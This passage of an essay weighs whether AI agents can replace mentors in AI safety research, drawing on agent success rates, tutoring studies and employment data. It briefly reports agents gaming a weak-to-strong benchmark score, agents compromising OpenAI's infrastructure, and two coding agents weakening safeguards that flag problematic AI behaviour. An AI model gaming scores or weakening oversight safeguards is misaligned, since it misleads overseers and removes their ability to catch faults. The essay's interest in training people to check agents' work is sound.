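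Funding should also pay directly for the teaching that tends to be lost when mentors have too many trainees. A grant could allow a mentor to take only two trainees and work with them on a question that may not yield a paper for a year or more. A mentor under pressure to take ten would be unlikely to do this without the grant, because it would look like poor value when measured by the number of people trained.

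## Whether AI systems reduce the need for mentors

A funder that has money but too few mentors can now buy research work without hiring anyone. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use AI agents for much of the coding and experimenting that junior staff used to do. These systems carry out tasks with many steps and need little help. Agents might also teach beginners, which would let each mentor take on more of them. But experienced people still have to spend time judging the code, results and papers that agents produce.

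So far, AI agents have taken over a good deal of junior research work and have increased the amount of judging needed. The evidence on teaching with AI is mixed, and hardly any of it concerns research.

### Agents that do junior research work

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it estimated how often its agents finished a task without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

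| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may explain only part of the improvement since March.

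Anthropic measures AI's share of the work rather than its success rate. It estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) adds that Claude worked with people on more than 90 per cent of the research and did no part of it entirely on its own. About 30,000 agents ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

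METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the difference. Globaia, summarising the assessment, attributes the speed-up mainly to AI helping researchers rather than AI working on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

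Agents seem to have less research taste than technical skill, though the gap may be closing. OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". When asked about certain ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited people. They said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI quotes one researcher as having "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

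An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows what agents can do in AI safety when progress on a problem can be scored. It used a test by Collin Burns and colleagues in which a strong model learns from a weak model's answers. The score is how much of the gap the strong model closes between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. Two Anthropic researchers spent a week on existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five days and closed 97 per cent.

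The result was less useful than one would expect from the score. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method in training one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents had also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as telling the strong model to choose the most common answer. People had to notice this, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The experiment therefore resembles the routine work of the bubble-chamber laboratories, with agents in place of scanners and a few experts to write the procedure and study the odd cases.

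### When delegating to an agent saves time

An agent saves an expert time only if she can check its work much faster than she could do it herself. Suppose a task would take her three hours. She spends 15 minutes writing instructions for an agent and 30 minutes checking the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the task herself.

| Agent's success rate | Her time if checking takes half an hour | Her time if checking takes two hours |
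|---|---|---|
| 79% | 1.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 46% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 25% | 3.0 hours | 4.5 hours |

These success rates are OpenAI's, but the other numbers are invented. If checking is quick, she saves more than half her time on the most suitable tasks and nothing on the least suitable. If checking is slow, she would usually do better to work alone. In practice, a failed attempt may still be partly useful, or a hint may be enough to fix it. In the six months to July 2026, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

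A beginner would probably take longer than the agent and make mistakes too. But an hour spent correcting a beginner may help to produce a future mentor, while the same hour with an agent usually produces only the corrected work. An expert who wants results this month has good reason to choose the agent, even if the field would gain more over ten years from the beginner.

Cost may also limit how far a small organisation can match the AI companies' use of agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, or four times the $150,000 a year assumed earlier for employing a safety researcher. A charity could use cheaper models or fewer agents, but if it tried to work as OpenAI does, it might be limited by money rather than by a shortage of mentors.

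### What beginners learn from AI

AI has already replaced some of the help that experienced people give. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours, where researchers could bring experiments that would not run. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels. Colleagues told OpenAI that agents were very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

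When AI agents answer newcomers' questions, the people who used to answer them are freed, and newcomers no longer have to wait to learn why a program crashed. But newcomers may also lose chances to learn other things, such as through the feedback that new engineers at the online retailer got from colleagues who sat nearby. A colleague asked about a crash might have gone beyond the question and asked why the newcomer was running the experiment at all.

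Experiments in schools and universities show that how much students learn with an AI tutor depends heavily on its design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice sessions than those with only books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A second version of the chatbot gave hints that teachers had helped to write, instead of answers. Pupils who used it did 127 per cent better in practice than those with only books and notes, and about as well in the exam.

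The hints avoided the harm but left no clear lasting benefit. Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard got a better result in a physics course with 194 students, where a carefully prepared AI tutor taught one lesson and an instructor taught another. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But the test came straight after the lesson, and its questions had known answers. Neither experiment shows whether an AI tutor can teach someone to choose a research problem.

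In jobs, too, AI can improve beginners' work without teaching them much. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those with access to an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code. The tasks took only about half an hour, so the study doesn't show how people fare after a year of such work.

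Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found more encouraging results in a study of 5,172 customer support workers. An AI assistant that suggested replies during chats raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least experienced workers gained most, probably because the system had learned from the best workers' conversations and passed on what they did. Some of that was tacit knowledge that the best workers might not have been able to explain. During outages, workers who had used the system still did better than they had before it arrived, so they seem to have learned something. But few researchers get as much practice with such quick results as support workers, who handle many short cases and soon see whether each customer is satisfied.

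AI can also help the teacher. In another Stanford experiment, Rose Wang and colleagues studied 900 online school tutors and gave some of them an AI system that suggested what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. This help could suit a programme such as SPAR, which takes many mentors who have only recently finished a fellowship. An agent could suggest a control experiment the mentor has overlooked, or point out that someone has already tried the idea.

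All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and today's models are much better at mathematics, programming and explanation. They may also be better tutors, but they can do more of the beginner's work, which makes it easier to finish a project without learning how to do one.

### More work than experts can judge

People MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors did. The experienced engineers could see when AI-written code was poorly designed and tell the system how to improve it. Juniors often accepted whatever it wrote, and the resulting tangled code had to be rewritten. The interviewees thought that using AI might therefore require more of people rather than less. These were impressions. Agents have also improved considerably since then, so a junior today may have fewer bad designs to notice, though the remaining faults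 may be harder to find.

The amount of output is a problem even for experts. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day. If a researcher needed ten minutes to review each hour of an agent's work, reviewing would fill nearly all of an eight-hour workday. OpenAI's researchers presumably review much less than that, and agents can check one another, but researchers still have to decide how far to trust those checks.

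Agents can also create work for safety researchers by misbehaving. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened security. Its researchers' contributions to safety and alignment, measured in weeks of work, rose by 77 per cent between January and September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked this increase to new staff, people moving into safety from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the experienced people who dealt with such problems would otherwise have had more time for research or teaching.

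AI has made research easy to produce in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Many of the results came with formal versions that a computer can check step by step, so people don't have to be experts to confirm that those proofs are right. People still have to decide whether a theorem is interesting and what to do with it.

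The organisers of STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing and a leading conference in its subject, think this has become a serious burden. The 2025 and 2026 meetings each received about 800 papers. For 2027, the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or many more without new rules. They introduced new rules, but the public list of submissions still shows 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 committee members, compared with about 8 if there had been 800.

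AI has helped people solve important open problems in the past year, so some of the additional papers must be very good. But the organisers point out that people can now make progress on a major problem without understanding it or knowing why anyone cares about it. They expect many more mediocre papers, since authors from outside the field may not know how high its standards are. They also worry that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions at the conference.

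Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers, which the organisers publish with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the result compares with earlier work. Reviewers need not watch it, but STOC allows them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

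The video lets a reviewer find out fairly quickly whether the authors understand their paper, which AI has made harder to tell from the text. It cannot show that the proof is correct. To make the video, newcomers also need the kind of knowledge they usually get from a mentor, such as why a problem matters and which part of a solution is new. A student working alone with AI might prove a good theorem and still be unable to explain its importance to an expert. But AI could also coach her for the talk, and an experienced author may be a bad speaker. STOC calls the rules experiments and will announce its decisions in February 2027.

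This kind of screening would be harder in AI safety than in theoretical computer science, where researchers agree on what counts as a proof. If a hundred agents each report a method that makes a model more honest, a reviewer still has to judge whether the tests measured honesty, and a fluent presentation by the author would not settle that.

### Whether fewer junior posts mean fewer mentors

If organisations give junior work to agents, fewer people may get the practice they need to become senior. The best-known evidence that this has begun comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software engineering and customer service. Their employment fell by 16 per cent relative to young people in jobs less exposed to AI, after allowing for changes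 that affected whole firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations were unaffected. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people used AI to replace work rather than to assist with it.

The three economists revised the study in August 2026, and the Chinese commentator 冷眸 (2026) summarises the new results in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*. The gap between the two groups of young people, by a simpler measure than the one behind the 16 per cent figure, grew from about 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The revised study found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy.

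The 19 per cent figure compares two groups with their own earlier trends. It does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs to AI, and the economists do not present it as proof that AI caused the difference. Part of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in some national surveys.

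Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no such effect in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, which used a national survey to check whether graduates had unusual trouble finding work in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

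Both findings could be true. If a computer science graduate cannot get a programming job and becomes a shop manager, she is employed and does not add to Fairlie and Wu's figures, but she is missing from software companies' payrolls. Her absence there matters more for the supply of mentors than whether she has a job. 冷眸 argues that searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in tables let newcomers develop judgement safely, and that employers see that AI can do these tasks but forget that people need to practise them.

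Neither study covers AI safety, where fellowships have been taking more people every year. The pressure is more likely to appear in permanent jobs. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would, hypothetically, give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. Respondents did not say which colleagues they would lose, but a team that had to choose would probably keep the people who could direct agents.

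A shortage of junior jobs would not slow the growth in mentors for some time. In the earlier growth example, trainees take four years to become mentors, and the number of mentors grows at a rate of 0.21 per year, doubling every 3.3 years. Suppose the shortage halves the share of trainees who become mentors, starting with this year's intake. The number of mentors would keep growing as before until 2030, because everyone who will become a mentor by then has already started training. Growth would later settle at about 0.13 per year, and the doubling time would rise to more than five years.

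AI could offset this. If agents answered so many routine questions that each mentor could take on four trainees instead of two, growth would eventually return to 0.21 even with the lower share. If AI also helped trainees mature faster, the field would grow faster than before. But these gains would occur only if organisations used the saved time for teaching, and they may prefer to use it for more research.

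### When AI removes the limit and when it moves it

AI removes the need for mentors most completely when a problem is already well chosen and a machine can check the answer. A safety organisation that needs more software for running tests, or more proofs of stated theorems, can get them by buying more computing power. The organisation needs an expert to specify the work, but not one for every three people doing it. Some employers wanted teams of fifty Iterators in 2024, but the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to replace most of an Iterator's skills within a few years.

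Speeding up work soon reaches a limit if people still have to judge the results. Suppose a researcher spends 24 hours a week running experiments and 16 choosing and interpreting them. If agents ran them all instantly and for free, she could complete two and a half times as many, and choosing and interpreting them would fill her 40 hours. OpenAI similarly expects that, in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and hold back progress. The field would produce more per expert, but it would need experts as much as before, and they would have even less time for beginners.

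AI would remove this limit too if it acquired good research taste. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before a beginner who starts training now would be ready to mentor anyone in the example field. If OpenAI succeeds, the reasons people now give for needing many of the mentors that AI safety is trying to train may no longer apply. An organisation that expected OpenAI to succeed might sensibly stop hiring beginners and spend the money on computing power. If it were wrong, it would find out in about 2028 and would then need several years to train the people it had turned away.

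AI safety has a further reason to keep some experts who can work without AI's help. An untrustworthy system might produce flawed safety research or approve another system's flaws. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A person who has learned only by reading agents' conclusions would struggle to catch that. A fellowship could therefore have its fellows do some experiments by hand before they delegate any, and give them agents' reports with deliberate mistakes to find. Both would slow the fellows' research, and a mentor would have to spend time preparing the reports.
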